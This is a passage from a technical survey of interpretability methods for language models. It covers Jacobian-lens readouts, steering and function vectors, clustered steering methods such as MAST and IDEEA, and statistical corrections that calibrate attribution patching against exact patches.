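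E[f′(a)] = E[ f(a)(a − ā) ] / s² = Cov(f(a), a) / Var(a).

The right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares line. This result is known as Stein's lemma. For vectors, with covariance matrix Σ, it becomes

E[J] = Cov(f(a), a) Σ⁻¹.

Yan and colleagues applied the lemma to the Jacobian lens in August 2026. If activations are Gaussian and determine the later outputs, the lens matrix is the best linear predictor of the average final state at the current and later positions, apart from a constant term that the lens omits.

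If the activations are not Gaussian, the two slopes can be far apart. In the example with activations of −4 and +2, the least-squares line goes through both points on the logistic curve and has a slope of 0.144, more than twice the average slope of 0.061. It crosses the steep part of the curve, where there are no inputs. Yan and colleagues give the exact difference. Write the gradient of log p(a) as −Σ⁻¹(a − ā) + r(a), where the remainder r(a) is zero everywhere only for a Gaussian. Then

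least-squares slope − E[J] = E[ (f(a) − E[f(a)]) r(a)ᵀ ].

The difference depends on how the output covaries with the distribution's departures from a Gaussian shape. If f is linear, the difference is zero for any distribution, because both slopes equal the slope of f.

Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian. The activations have heavy tails, and a few values are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. For a nonlinear network, this means the lens can't exactly equal the best linear predictor, but it doesn't establish how large the error is. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the errors from non-Gaussian shape and from curvature both shrank towards the output, so the lens is closer to a best linear predictor in later layers.

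Even if activations were Gaussian, the derivation would have another weakness. It treats the later output as a function of one activation, but in a transformer the output also depends on the rest of the text. Suppose an earlier word makes "Paris" a likely continuation and also raises an activation that has no effect on the output. The Jacobian for that activation is zero, but the least-squares slope is positive because the activation predicts "Paris". Stein's lemma only guarantees that the two slopes agree when the rest of the context is unrelated to the activation.

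The tuned lens gives very different readouts. On the prompt about Mars, it showed the answer "red" from layer 38 onwards and largely skipped the intermediate steps. This may be partly because a trained predictor can use anything that correlates with the answer, whereas a Jacobian includes only what the activation itself would change.

### Reading one activation with an average map

The lens applies a Jacobian averaged over a thousand texts to an activation from one text, so treating the result as the activation's effect in that text risks the ecological fallacy. In its own context x, the activation h has a first-order effect of J(x)h, but the lens computes J_ℓh. If a concept usually makes the model output a word but the current context prevents this, the word can still appear in the readout. A feature whose effect changes sign depending on a key in the context can be missing from the readout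 even when the model is using it, because its opposite effects cancel in the average.

The Anthropic researchers accept this loss of accuracy on individual prompts to get a map that does not depend on context. Their defence is sound if they claim only that an activation contains something the model is generally disposed to say. A claim about how the model uses that concept in a particular text needs separate evidence. They provide some by swapping one intermediate concept for another on individual prompts and checking whether the answer changes to match.

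*How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) compares readouts from the average Jacobian with readouts from each input's own Jacobian. It measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each readout and the model's actual output, and how highly each readout ranks a known intermediate concept. Each rank in the table is the average of the median ranks for six tasks. Lower is better in every column.

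| Model | Divergence, average Jacobian | Divergence, own Jacobian | Concept rank, average Jacobian | Concept rank, own Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 10.4 | 6.8 | 462 | 466 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 7.3 | 4.1 | 251 | 461 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 4.7 | 3.3 | 24 | 187 |

The input's own Jacobian was closer to the output in all three models, but the average Jacobian ranked intermediate concepts better in OLMo and LLaMA, and about equally well in Qwen. This fits the researchers' reason for averaging, because the output belongs to one context, while the model could say the intermediate concept in many contexts.

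The two methods nearly tied overall in Qwen, but their results differed widely between tasks. On questions that need several steps of recall, the median rank was 5 with the average Jacobian and 45 with the input's own. On arithmetic, where the concept is an intermediate result, it was 35 with the average and 1 with the input's own. One task with ranks above 2,500 for both methods dominates the overall figure. In all three models, the average Jacobian did better on multi-step recall, multilingual prompts and misspelt words, while the input's own did better on arithmetic. Averaging would therefore lose information useful for studying how a model calculates.

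Mackey and colleagues also examined which parts of the Jacobians cancel in the average. Near an input, real activations vary in only some directions. The researchers estimated these directions and separated each Jacobian's response to them from its response to all others. They measured coherence as the squared size of the average matrix divided by the average squared size of the individual matrices, which is 1 if all the matrices are identical. For the directions in which activations vary, coherence in Qwen was 64% of the full Jacobian's at layer 4 but only 13% at layer 24. This percentage fell similarly in LLaMA and less in OLMo.

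A lens built from these directions alone performed much worse. The median rank of the intermediate concept over all prompts went from 24 to 84 in Qwen, from 14 to 125 in OLMo and from 5 to 34 in LLaMA. Much of the average Jacobian's usefulness therefore comes from the network's response to changes that rarely occur in real activations.

Later methods also apply the average map to individual cases. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find directions for doubt and certainty, then scores a model's uncertainty at each token of its reasoning. A combined score outperformed established measures of uncertainty on individual answers from three reasoning models, which is the kind of test a claim about single answers requires. But the combined score also includes the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, so its success is not evidence for the average Jacobian alone.

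### Replications on other models

An independent attempt to use the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 failed. On 60 prompts, the logit lens ranked the model's own most likely next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. However, next-token prediction is a poor test of a tool for finding intermediate concepts. The Anthropic researchers had also found that their lens was the worst of the three lenses at this task. They consider this desirable because the directions that best predict the output are not the ones that best reveal the steps towards it.

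In GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the tokens one to five positions ahead. This result is harder to dismiss than the first because the lens's matrix includes effects on later positions. However, the test still measured text prediction rather than concept recovery, and it used only one layer.

In the GPT-2 experiments, a few positions also had a large effect on the average. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each text improved the typical rank in the early layers of GPT-2 small from about 8,300 to about 400, still far worse than the logit lens. The Anthropic researchers saw no meaningful improvement in their own model when they left out the first several tokens.

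Mackey and colleagues ranked known intermediate concepts, so their results are a better guide to smaller models. Over all prompts, the median rank (lower is better) was 24 for the Jacobian lens and 39 for the logit lens in Qwen, 5 and 6 in LLaMA, and 14 and 10 in OLMo. The clear advantage that the Anthropic researchers reported for the Jacobian lens is much smaller in LLaMA and reversed in OLMo.

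At Anthropic's request, an outside reviewer assessed the work and reproduced several of its findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, averaging over only 25 texts. The reviewer considered the lens useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model's reasoning but less useful for confirming them, and expected its errors to matter more in interventions than in readouts.

Readouts from early layers are often unintelligible, either because those layers contain little that the model could put into words or because the lens fails to detect what is there. *R-Lens* describes a small change to the backward pass that reduces the errors gradients accumulate. The modified lens detects some relevant concepts that the original misses entirely, so a concept can be present even when the original lens does not detect it.

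### The missing comparison with the mean

None of these experiments compares the average Jacobian with the Jacobian at the mean activation, so they do not show how much the two differ in a language model. To make the comparison, a researcher who has already computed a thousand Jacobians for a layer would need only one more, at the mean activation and in a stated context.

Adler and colleagues found that MLPs respond quite differently to a mean activation. This does not settle whether the slope at the mean activation equals the average slope. For F = a², the two slopes are equal, even though the output at the mean differs from the average output whenever a varies.

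## Experiments that add or insert a mean activation

An average Jacobian summarises how a network responds to a change in its activations, whereas a steering vector is an average of the changes themselves. Researchers compute the vector once from many examples, then add it on every new prompt. The mean vector may not affect the network in the same way as the individual activations it was averaged from. Even if it does, its average effect over many prompts may poorly predict its effect on any one of them.

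### How researchers build the vectors

The usual way to steer a trait, such as willingness to accept correction, is contrastive activation addition. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, apply it to multiple-choice questions with two answers, only one of which shows the trait. They run the model on the question with each answer in turn and save the residual stream at the answer token in one layer. If δ is the activation for the matching answer minus the activation for the other answer, the steering vector is

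v = E[δ].

On a new prompt, they add λv to the activation at the last token, where the multiplier λ sets the strength.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, build a function vector for a task such as giving the opposite of a word. They first average each attention head's output at the last token across prompts with worked examples ("hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?"). They then replace one head's output with its average on corrupted prompts, in which the pairs no longer match ("house → cold, eagle → small"). The head's effect on a prompt is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the mean outputs of the heads with the largest average effects.

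In both methods the inserted value is a mean, but the researchers measure its effect on each real prompt, so averaging the results gives the average effect directly. The averaging of the vector still matters if the network is nonlinear. Suppose a researcher added a randomly chosen example's own δ to each prompt instead of v. By the expansion that relates resample ablation to mean ablation,

E[F(x, a + λδ)] − E[F(x, a + λv)] ≈ ½ λ² tr(HΣ),

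where Σ is the covariance of the differences and H is the Hessian at the steered activation, averaged over prompts. The discrepancy grows with the square of the multiplier. A mean vector could therefore match individual differences at low strength and depart from them at high strength.

### A real activation in place of a class mean

Shih and colleagues tested this substitution on a task where the correct response to an edit is known. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to read a starting state and a list of moves, then write down the state after each move. Part of the state depends only on which moves occurred. The rest is a hidden bit that depends on their order, so the model has to keep track of it. The task had two versions, with different rules for updating the bit.

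The researchers edited the activation at the token where the model had just written the hidden bit. They subtracted the mean activation for the current bit from the mean for the opposite bit, restricted the difference to a 16-dimensional subspace, and added it to the activation without changing the written token. If the model uses this activation to track the state, it should then apply the next move to the opposite bit. The model did so on 80% of test items in one version and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for edits in a random subspace of the same size.

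They then inserted the activation from a single real occurrence of the opposite state. They chose occurrences where the next bit in the source text differed from the correct next bit in the new text, so copying the source's next bit would give the wrong answer. The model gave the correct next bit on 80% and 90% of items, so one real activation worked as well as the edit built from class means.

The conditions favoured this result. The hidden bit has only two values, and the model stores it in one or two of 3,584 dimensions, so two occurrences of the same state can differ in almost every other direction without affecting the next step. The model had also learned to write the bit down, whereas models trained only on final answers responded to the edit no better than chance.

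### Function vectors and natural activations

Ordinary language tasks have no known rule for updating a state, so Shih and colleagues used a weaker test for them. They gave each model ten worked examples with shuffled answers, which hides the task, and tried to restore the right answer on 64 new prompts. As a reference, they replaced the last token's activation at the chosen layer and every later one with its value from the unshuffled prompt. This patch made both models prefer the right answer on every prompt.

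The table gives each intervention's average effect as a percentage of the reference effect. The vectors in the last four rows have the same length as the function vector.

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Function vector, shortened to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Real activation from the unshuffled prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
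| The prompt's own natural change, lengthened | 61.2% | −10.1% |
| Average natural change on other prompts, lengthened | 61.3% | 8.5% |
| Function vector for another task | 66.5% | −2.8% |
| Random direction | 17.5% | −31.6% |

The function vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Shortening them to the natural length removed nearly all of their effect, but a linear response would also produce this drop. In Qwen, the full-length effect of 54.4% divided by 77 is 0.7%, which matches the measured value. In Llama, 82.4% divided by 26 is 3.2%, which is within the confidence interval of −0.2% to 3.5%. The experiment shows that the vectors' effect depends on their size, but it doesn't show that the response is nonlinear.

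The real, unaveraged activation from the matching prompt also had almost no effect, so averaging does not explain why the vectors fail to recreate a natural activation. The selected heads are apparently in layers 13 to 18, but the researchers added the vectors at layers 7 and 8, so the way the vectors were constructed gives little reason to expect a match.

The most direct test of averaging compares the effect of a prompt's own natural change with that of the average change on other prompts. In Qwen, the two had the same effect. But a vector for an unrelated task did slightly better than both, so the model may respond similarly to many large changes to its activations, which weakens the result as evidence about averaging. In Llama, neither effect was distinguishable from zero. Shih and colleagues chose the two settings for their strong steering effects and intervened only at the last token,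 so other tasks and positions could behave differently.

### What an average keeps

Averaging preserves what the examples share, which can include features the researcher did not intend to capture, such as the prompt's format. Opiełka and colleagues showed this with seven concepts, such as antonyms and plurals. They presented each concept as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. In four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, a concept's function vector from open-ended prompts was nearly perpendicular to its function vector from multiple-choice prompts.

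The researchers then added antonym vectors to prompts that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended in the word "salty". In Llama 3.1 70B, the vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts mainly raised the probability of the first pieces of French words. The vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because every example answer in those prompts started with one.

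To reduce this dependence on format, Opiełka and colleagues instead selected heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a concept, whatever the format. The resulting "concept vectors" raised "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points in the same test. They generalized better across formats than function vectors but had a smaller effect when the formats matched. The two methods' top five heads did not overlap in any of the four models.

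Changes of wording seem to matter much less than changes of answer format. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, built function vectors for 12 tasks in six models, using eight wordings of each task. Each vector was the mean activation on 15 prompts with worked examples minus the mean on 15 prompts without them. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, applying a vector built with one wording to another lowered accuracy by less than 10 percentage points on the best tasks, and by at most 17.6 points on any task that steering could perform. All the wordings asked for the answer itself, so the experiment didn't test the change to multiple choice that caused problems for Opiełka and colleagues.

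Nadaf's data also contain a version of the ecological fallacy. An earlier study of three tasks found a correlation of −0.57 between the similarity of two wordings' vectors and the success of transfer between them, which suggested that more similar vectors transferred worse. The correlation came from differences between the tasks, two of which barely worked, and it disappeared within individual tasks. With 12 tasks, the pooled correlation was between −0.20 and +0.13, depending on the model.

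### Prompts that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues measured how individual prompts respond to steering in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, using 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as self-awareness and short-sightedness. For each prompt, they tried seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, recorded the logit difference between the answer that matched the trait and the other answer, and fitted a straight line to the results. They call the line's slope the prompt's steerability. As with Estes's straight-line learning curves, the slope fitted to a dataset's average scores equals the average of its prompts' slopes.

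The individual slopes varied greatly. In several datasets almost half were negative, meaning the vector pushed the model away from the intended trait. The slopes usually formed a single group around the median where steering worked well, but often formed two groups where it worked badly, sometimes with one below zero.

Part of this variation was unrelated to the trait. The researchers had randomised whether the matching answer was labelled A or B so that the letters would cancel in the mean, but the slopes still depended on the letter. In a dataset about accepting correction, the vector worked better when the matching answer was B, while in one about self-awareness it worked better when it was A. Many datasets had a similar bias towards "Yes" or "No". Balancing the examples removes the letter from v, but each new prompt still has a letter in its context x, and the effect depends on both v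 and x. These biases accounted for much of the variance in some datasets and very little in others.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better training prompts make steering more reliable. For each of 36 datasets, the researchers built vectors for Llama2-7B-Chat in seven ways, by including or leaving out the answer, an instruction and five worked examples. They built each vector from 250 training examples and tested it on 500 others. All seven methods moved the average towards the intended trait, but 29–43% of test prompts moved in the opposite direction. In individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. No method was clearly best, although the vectors from different methods had cosine similarities as low as 0.07.

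These percentages count a tiny shift in the wrong direction the same as a large one, so they do not measure how much harm the vectors do. Both studies also score only the choice between two short answers, and a vector could be more or less reliable when the model writes freely.

### Agreement among the differences

Braun and colleagues found that the training data can predict which datasets steering will work on. They computed the cosine between each training example's difference δ and the steering vector, which is the mean of those differences. In the datasets that were easiest to steer, most of the differences pointed roughly the same way as the mean, while in the hardest ones many were close to perpendicular to it. Datasets whose differences agreed more closely tended to have larger average effects and fewer prompts that steering moved in the wrong direction.

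A simple model relates this measure to the similarity between examples. Suppose all the differences have length r and any two have a cosine of c. For a large sample, the dot product of one difference with the mean is cr², and the mean has length r√c, so

cos(δ, v) = cr² / (r · r√c) = √c.

If the cosine between two examples is typically only 0.04, each example still has a cosine of 0.2 with the mean. Examples can therefore agree moderately with the steering vector while agreeing very weakly with each other.

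Datasets were also easier to steer when the steering direction separated the two kinds of activation better. Braun and colleagues measured this separation as the distance between the two group means along the direction, divided by the typical standard deviation within a group. If both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, a value of 4 puts about 2% of activations on the wrong side of the midpoint, while a value of 1 puts 31% there. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

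These are relations between datasets, so reading them as rules about individual prompts would repeat Robinson's problem. High agreement predicts that few prompts in a dataset will move the wrong way, but not which ones. To first order, the effect on a prompt x is λ g(x)·v, where g(x) is the gradient of the score on that prompt. The sign of the effect therefore depends on the new prompt's gradient, which agreement among the training examples' δ's does not measure.

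### Clusters and the space between them

If activations form clusters, their overall mean can lie in the empty space between them. Experiments that insert a mean activation, such as mean ablation and the search for function-vector heads, can then replace a real activation with a point in that space. The same geometry is commonly used to explain poor steering, but steering adds a mean difference to a real activation, so it does not move the activation to the overall mean. Steering may instead fail because the mean difference points in a direction that suits none of the clusters.

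For example, suppose the useful change is +1 along some direction for 75% of prompts and −1 for the other 25%, and that each unit of useful change raises the score by one point. The mean vector is +0.5. Adding it raises the score by 0.5 on 75% of prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the other 25%, for an average effect of +0.25. Giving each prompt its own cluster's vector would raise every score by 1.

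Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *MAST*, looked for such clusters in LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. For each of four visual tasks, they divided 128 examples into five clusters and saved each cluster's medoid, the example closest to all the others in the cluster. To steer the model on a new question, MAST finds the three medoids whose contexts are most similar to the question and adds a weighted combination of their clusters' directions.

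The cosines below compare steering directions within each task, averaged over its clusters. The accuracies are on held-out questions. "One mean vector" refers to contrastive activation addition at its best strength.

| Task | Cosine between clusters | Cosine with the global mean | No steering | One mean vector | MAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relation | 0.223 | 0.576 | 59.6% | 56.2% | 79.0% |
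| Counting | 0.356 | 0.654 | 47.5% | 46.7% | 53.8% |
| Distance | 0.030 | 0.418 | 23.3% | 22.9% | 39.6% |
| Depth | 0.055 | 0.364 | 73.3% | 73.1% | 99.6% |

Five perpendicular directions of equal length would each have a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.447, with their mean, so a cosine of 0.418 is about what unrelated directions would give. The distance and depth directions are therefore roughly perpendicular. However, the cosines between clusters compare medoids, and each medoid is a single example. Some of the disagreement is probably noise in individual examples, which would exist even inside a uniform cluster. Comparing the clusters' mean directions would separate this noise from differences between the clusters.

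MAST averaged 68.0% accuracy, compared with 50.9% for the unsteered model. The single mean vector reached 49.7%, less than a random direction of matched length (52.3%). The comparison favours MAST in one respect, because its directions come from examples sorted by task, whereas the same mean vector is used for all four tasks. An intermediate method would be to compute one mean vector per task and use the matching one for each question, but Chen and colleagues report no clear test of this.

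The MAST experiment closest to adding one mean activation per task kept one medoid per task. Accuracy on validation questions was 35.9%, compared with 67.7% with five medoids per task and about 51% without steering. But a medoid is a single example, not a mean, and MAST by default blends the three nearest medoids, which always come from different tasks when each task has only one. The poor result therefore does not show that a task needs more than one direction.

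Other results also make the cause of the gain uncertain. An earlier method that routes inputs to clusters reached only 51.0% on the same questions, so clustering alone is not enough. MAST takes its directions from runs on correct and incorrect answers. When the researchers instead contrasted instructions to use and to ignore the image, steering reduced accuracy from 47.3% to 22.0%, although they tried only one pair of instructions. The gains were also smaller elsewhere, with average accuracy in Qwen2-VL-7B rising from 77.4% to 80.8%. On a test of whether LLaVA reports objects that are not in the picture, the improvement was about one percentage point.

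### Choosing a direction for each input

In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to text. In selected attention heads, IDEEA divides the activations for desired and undesired answers separately into two to six clusters each. It then pairs undesired clusters with desired ones so that the directions from undesired to desired are as nearly parallel as possible. During a run, it uses either the direction closest to the current activation's direction or the nearest cluster's direction.

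The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model that always declines to comment would otherwise score perfectly. ITI uses a fixed mean difference in selected heads, and CAA uses one in a whole layer. SEA uses fixed projections that keep directions associated with desired answers and remove those associated with undesired ones. The IDEEA column shows the version that picks the most closely aligned direction.

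| Model | No steering | ITI | CAA | SEA | IDEEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 7B | 0.567 | 0.509 | 0.757 | 0.873 | 0.785 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.706 | 0.752 | 0.747 | 0.835 | 0.792 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Llama3 8B | 0.689 | 0.681 | 0.704 | 0.727 | 0.815 |
| Gemma2 9B | 0.585 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.749 | 0.749 |
| Gemma2 2B | 0.279 | 0.463 | 0.294 | 0.271 | 0.572 |

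Averaged over the six models, the relative gain over no steering was 34.2% for IDEEA, 17.4% for SEA and 16.2% for ITI. Gemma2 2B strongly affects these averages because its low starting score makes relative gains large (105% for IDEEA). Without that model, the averages are about 20% for IDEEA, 21% for SEA and 6% for ITI, so IDEEA still leads ITI but no longer leads SEA. A fixed operation can therefore do as well as an input-dependent direction on most of these models.

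The results on other tasks are also mixed. When Wang and colleagues steered Llama3 8B to rewrite left-leaning opinions as right-leaning ones, the two versions of IDEEA succeeded 51% and 46% of the time, and CAA succeeded 46% of the time. On prompts designed to provoke toxic replies, IDEEA's better version produced safe replies 85% of the time and ITI 79%. Steering with one feature from a sparse autoencoder (a separately trained network that splits activations into interpretable parts) reached 92%. In a game about dividing money, IDEEA's better version raised four social traits by an average of 292%, and ITI raised them by 269%. A system prompt describing the desired way of deciding raised them by 460%, but the researchers regard that prompt as an artificial upper bound because it reveals the scoring criteria.

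### When one mean is enough

In the same table, steering with a single mean direction often gave most of the benefit. IDEEA's version that uses the most closely aligned direction beat the better fixed method for each model, ITI or CAA, by 0.11 on Llama3 8B and Gemma2 2B. On the other four models it was between 0.04 ahead and 0.02 behind, differences about the size of the standard deviation between test folds. Choosing the better fixed method after seeing the results slightly favors the fixed methods, and IDEEA's nearest-cluster version did beat ITI on the two models where the other version fell behind.

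Nadaf's function vectors also worked well on average. Steering lowered a task's mean accuracy in at most 1% of cases and raised accuracy by an average of 25 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model. These figures use the best layer and multiplier for each task, which makes them somewhat optimistic. Nadaf notes that steering could have produced them even if it had the opposite of its intended effect on many individual prompts.

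A single mean has an advantage that clustering partly gives up, because averaging cancels the peculiarities of individual examples. In the simple model with a typical cosine of c between differences, the means of two independent samples of n examples have a cosine of about

nc / (nc + 1 − c).

With c = 0.3, this is 0.68 for five examples, 0.93 for 30 and 0.99 for 250. Braun and colleagues saw the same pattern. Vectors from 5–30 examples varied so much that noise hid the differences between prompt types, while vectors from 200–500 examples had cosines above 0.99 with one another. Dividing 250 examples into five clusters leaves 50 for each direction, so the clusters have to differ by more than the noise added by using fewer examples.

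IDEEA's variants show this trade-off, as its directions became less reliable when they had more freedom to adapt to the input. When each input could combine its nearest desired cluster with its nearest undesired one, without the fixed pairing, the score fell by 0.033 on average and was lower on all six models. Letting the number of clusters vary from head to head reduced the score by a further 0.041.

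### Uneven effects and the gap

The average effect can equal the effect on the mean activation even when the vector moves some prompts in the wrong direction. In the example where prompts split 75% to 25%, the average effect of +0.25 is correct, and adding the vector to the mean activation in each context would give the same figure.

The average effect can still be estimated precisely when steering has the opposite of the intended effect on some prompts. If effects are normally distributed and a third of them are negative, the 500 test prompts that Braun and colleagues used for each dataset give a standard error of about 10% of the mean.

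None of these steering experiments added the vector to a mean activation and compared the result with the average over real prompts, so none measured the gap between the two. A researcher could measure it by inserting the mean activation into each test prompt, running the model with and without the steering vector, and subtracting the average change from the average change already measured on the real activations.

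## Studies that calibrate a cheap estimate with a few exact runs

For a single intervention, about a hundred exact measurements are usually enough to estimate the gap between its effect on an average input and its average effect across inputs. Repeating them for thousands of components soon takes too much compute, but a few exact measurements can still correct a faster estimate such as attribution patching.

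### Measuring the gap on a random sample

The researcher draws n inputs at random, runs the network on each with and without the intervention, and records the differences. Their mean estimates the average effect, with a standard error of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. The effect at the mean is a fixed number once the researcher has chosen a context and computed ā from the whole dataset, so subtracting it adds no sampling error. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is

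(sample mean − effect at the mean) ± 1.96 s/√n.

If s is 1.0, 100 inputs give a standard error of 0.1 and 400 give 0.05. Suppose 100 inputs have a mean effect of 0.5 and the run on the mean gives 0.9. The gap is −0.4, with an interval from about −0.6 to −0.2, so the shortcut clearly overstates the effect. If the run on the mean had given 0.6, the interval would be about −0.3 to +0.1, and the researcher would need more inputs to tell whether there is a gap.

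Using the same inputs for both runs reduces the standard error. If scores have a standard deviation of 3 both before and after the intervention, using a separate sample of 100 inputs for each run gives a standard error of 0.42 instead of 0.1.

The sample of 400 takes 800 runs instead of the shortcut's two, but detecting a large gap takes far fewer. In the logistic example, the individual effects were 0.029 and 0.011, so ten inputs give a standard error of about 0.003, while the gap is −0.211. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the number of runs grows as inputs times components, so the computation becomes heavy when many components are tested.

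### Adding the average error to a cheap estimate

Survey statisticians have long combined cheap and exact measurements. Write Δ for the exact effect on an input and Δ̂ for a cheap estimate of it. The researcher averages Δ̂ over a large set of N inputs, measures Δ on a random sample of n inputs, and adds the average error found there:

average effect ≈ mean of Δ̂ over N inputs + mean of (Δ − Δ̂) over n inputs.

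Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea for machine-learning predictions. For a simple mean, Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that their formula is identical to one that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976. The result is unbiased however poor the cheap estimates are, provided that the exact sample is random and the researcher did not use it to fit them. If the two sets of inputs are independent, the squared standard error is

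Var(Δ − Δ̂)/n + Var(Δ̂)/N.

The method therefore works well when the errors vary less than the effects. In an example with invented numbers, the standard deviation is 1.0 for the exact effects, 1.1 for the gradient estimates and 0.4 for the errors.

| Method | Estimated average effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimates on 10,000 prompts | 0.80 | 0.011 |
| Exact patches on 100 other prompts | 0.60 | 0.100 |
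| Both combined | 0.55 | 0.041 |

The gradient estimates averaged 0.85 on the 100 prompts, which is 0.25 too high. Subtracting this bias gives a combined estimate of 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. The small standard error in the top row does not include the bias.

The same calculation can start from the sample of exact runs. The gradient estimates for its prompts averaged 0.85, compared with 0.80 for the 10,000, so their exact effects were probably a little larger than usual too. Subtracting the difference of 0.05 from their average exact effect of 0.60 gives 0.55 again. Statisticians call a quantity that is quick to compute and used in this way a control variate. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) uses a Taylor expansion of the model as the control variate, and its estimates of feature importance vary much less between repetitions.

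Poor estimates can make the combined result less precise than the exact sample alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes a refinement that multiplies the adjustment by a factor λ, which shrinks towards zero when the estimates carry little information. The best value for a mean is Cov(Δ, Δ̂)/Var(Δ̂), or about 0.85 in the example. Because the researcher has to estimate λ, the result can still be less precise when the sample is very small. For normally distributed data, the refinement helps only if the correlation between estimated and exact effects exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of inputs in the exact sample. This threshold is 0.10 for 100 inputs and 0.35 for ten.

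Exact patches alone would need about 580 prompts to reach a standard error of 0.041. For one component, that takes less computation than the combined method, because attribution patching on 10,000 prompts takes as much as about 40,000 runs. But those gradients cover every component at once, so with the numbers above, the combined method takes less computation from about 80 components upward.

A trained predictor could also supply the low-compute estimates. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained language models to predict whether a patch would change a model's most likely answer. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of its own behaviour. The researchers balanced their data so that half of the patches changed the answer. Anyone using such predictions to estimate how often answers change would therefore have to measure the predictor's error on an ordinary random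 sample.

### Replacing one mean with several

A single run on the mean activation is no use as the cheap estimate in this formula, because it gives the same number c for every input. Adding the average error to c gives c + mean(Δ − c), which equals the mean of Δ over the inputs that were run exactly, so the run on the mean adds no precision.

Running the network on several means can help. The researcher divides the inputs into clusters, runs the network once on each cluster's mean activation, and weights the results by cluster size. The law of total variance splits the spread of activations into two parts:

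Var(a) = variance between cluster means + average variance within clusters.

When an intervention replaces an activation a with a fixed value, the gap between the effect on an average input and the average effect across inputs is, to second order, proportional to the variance of a. If the model is run on each cluster's mean instead of the overall mean, the gap is proportional only to the variance within clusters. The second-order approximation is exact if the score has the same curvature everywhere. For example, if the score is F = a², the intervention sets a to zero, and four inputs have activations of −5, −3, 3 and 5, the average effect is −17. The estimate is 0 from the overall mean and −16 from the means of the negative and positive clusters.

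| Clusters | Cluster means | Effect from cluster means | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 0 | −17 |
| (−5, −3) and (3, 5) | −4 and 4 | −16 | −1 |
| (−5, 3) and (−3, 5) | −1 and 1 | −1 | −16 |
| (−5, 5) and (−3, 3) | 0 and 0 | 0 | −17 |

Two clusters can remove nearly all of the gap or none of it, depending on how the inputs are grouped, which is another case of the modifiable areal unit problem. Grouping by sign also removes most of the gap for the logistic function. Adding 1 to these four activations changes its output by 0.029 on average. One run on the overall mean gives 0.231, while averaging the runs on the two cluster means gives 0.020.

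If the score is convex and the replacement value is fixed, Jensen's inequality guarantees that clustering never makes the gap larger. This guarantee doesn't extend to an added vector, because the gap then depends on changes in curvature. Clustering by activation also doesn't account for context that varies within a cluster.

Méloux and colleagues found that the grouping affects real circuits too. Their reference circuit for the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, found by replacing activations with an overall mean, had 28 connections and disagreed with the full model on 19% of inputs. Using a separate mean for each token position gave 33 connections and disagreement on 41% of inputs, so finer groups were not automatically better. The two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.298, which implies that they shared only 14 connections.

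This method uses clusters only to estimate an effect, whereas MAST uses them to choose steering directions. Because the estimate now differs between clusters, a random sample of exact measurements can correct it. Mozer recommends taking more exact measurements from groups where the errors vary most, a rule that Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. For example, two equally large clusters might have errors with standard deviations of 0.2 and 1.8. Splitting 100 measurements equally gives a standard error of 0.128, while taking 10 from the first cluster and 90 from the second gives 0.100.

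### Guided-AP

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* introduces Guided-AP, which learns the errors of attribution patching from exact patches. Guided-AP corrects the linearisation error on real inputs, so it does not measure the gap between the average effect across inputs and the effect on an average input.

One version works on a single prompt and applies the same correction to many components. In each layer, the researchers ranked the neurons by the size of their estimated effects, divided them into eight equal groups, and patched 64 neurons drawn evenly from the groups. They added the median error for these neurons to the estimate for every neuron they had not patched. They then ran another 192 exact patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

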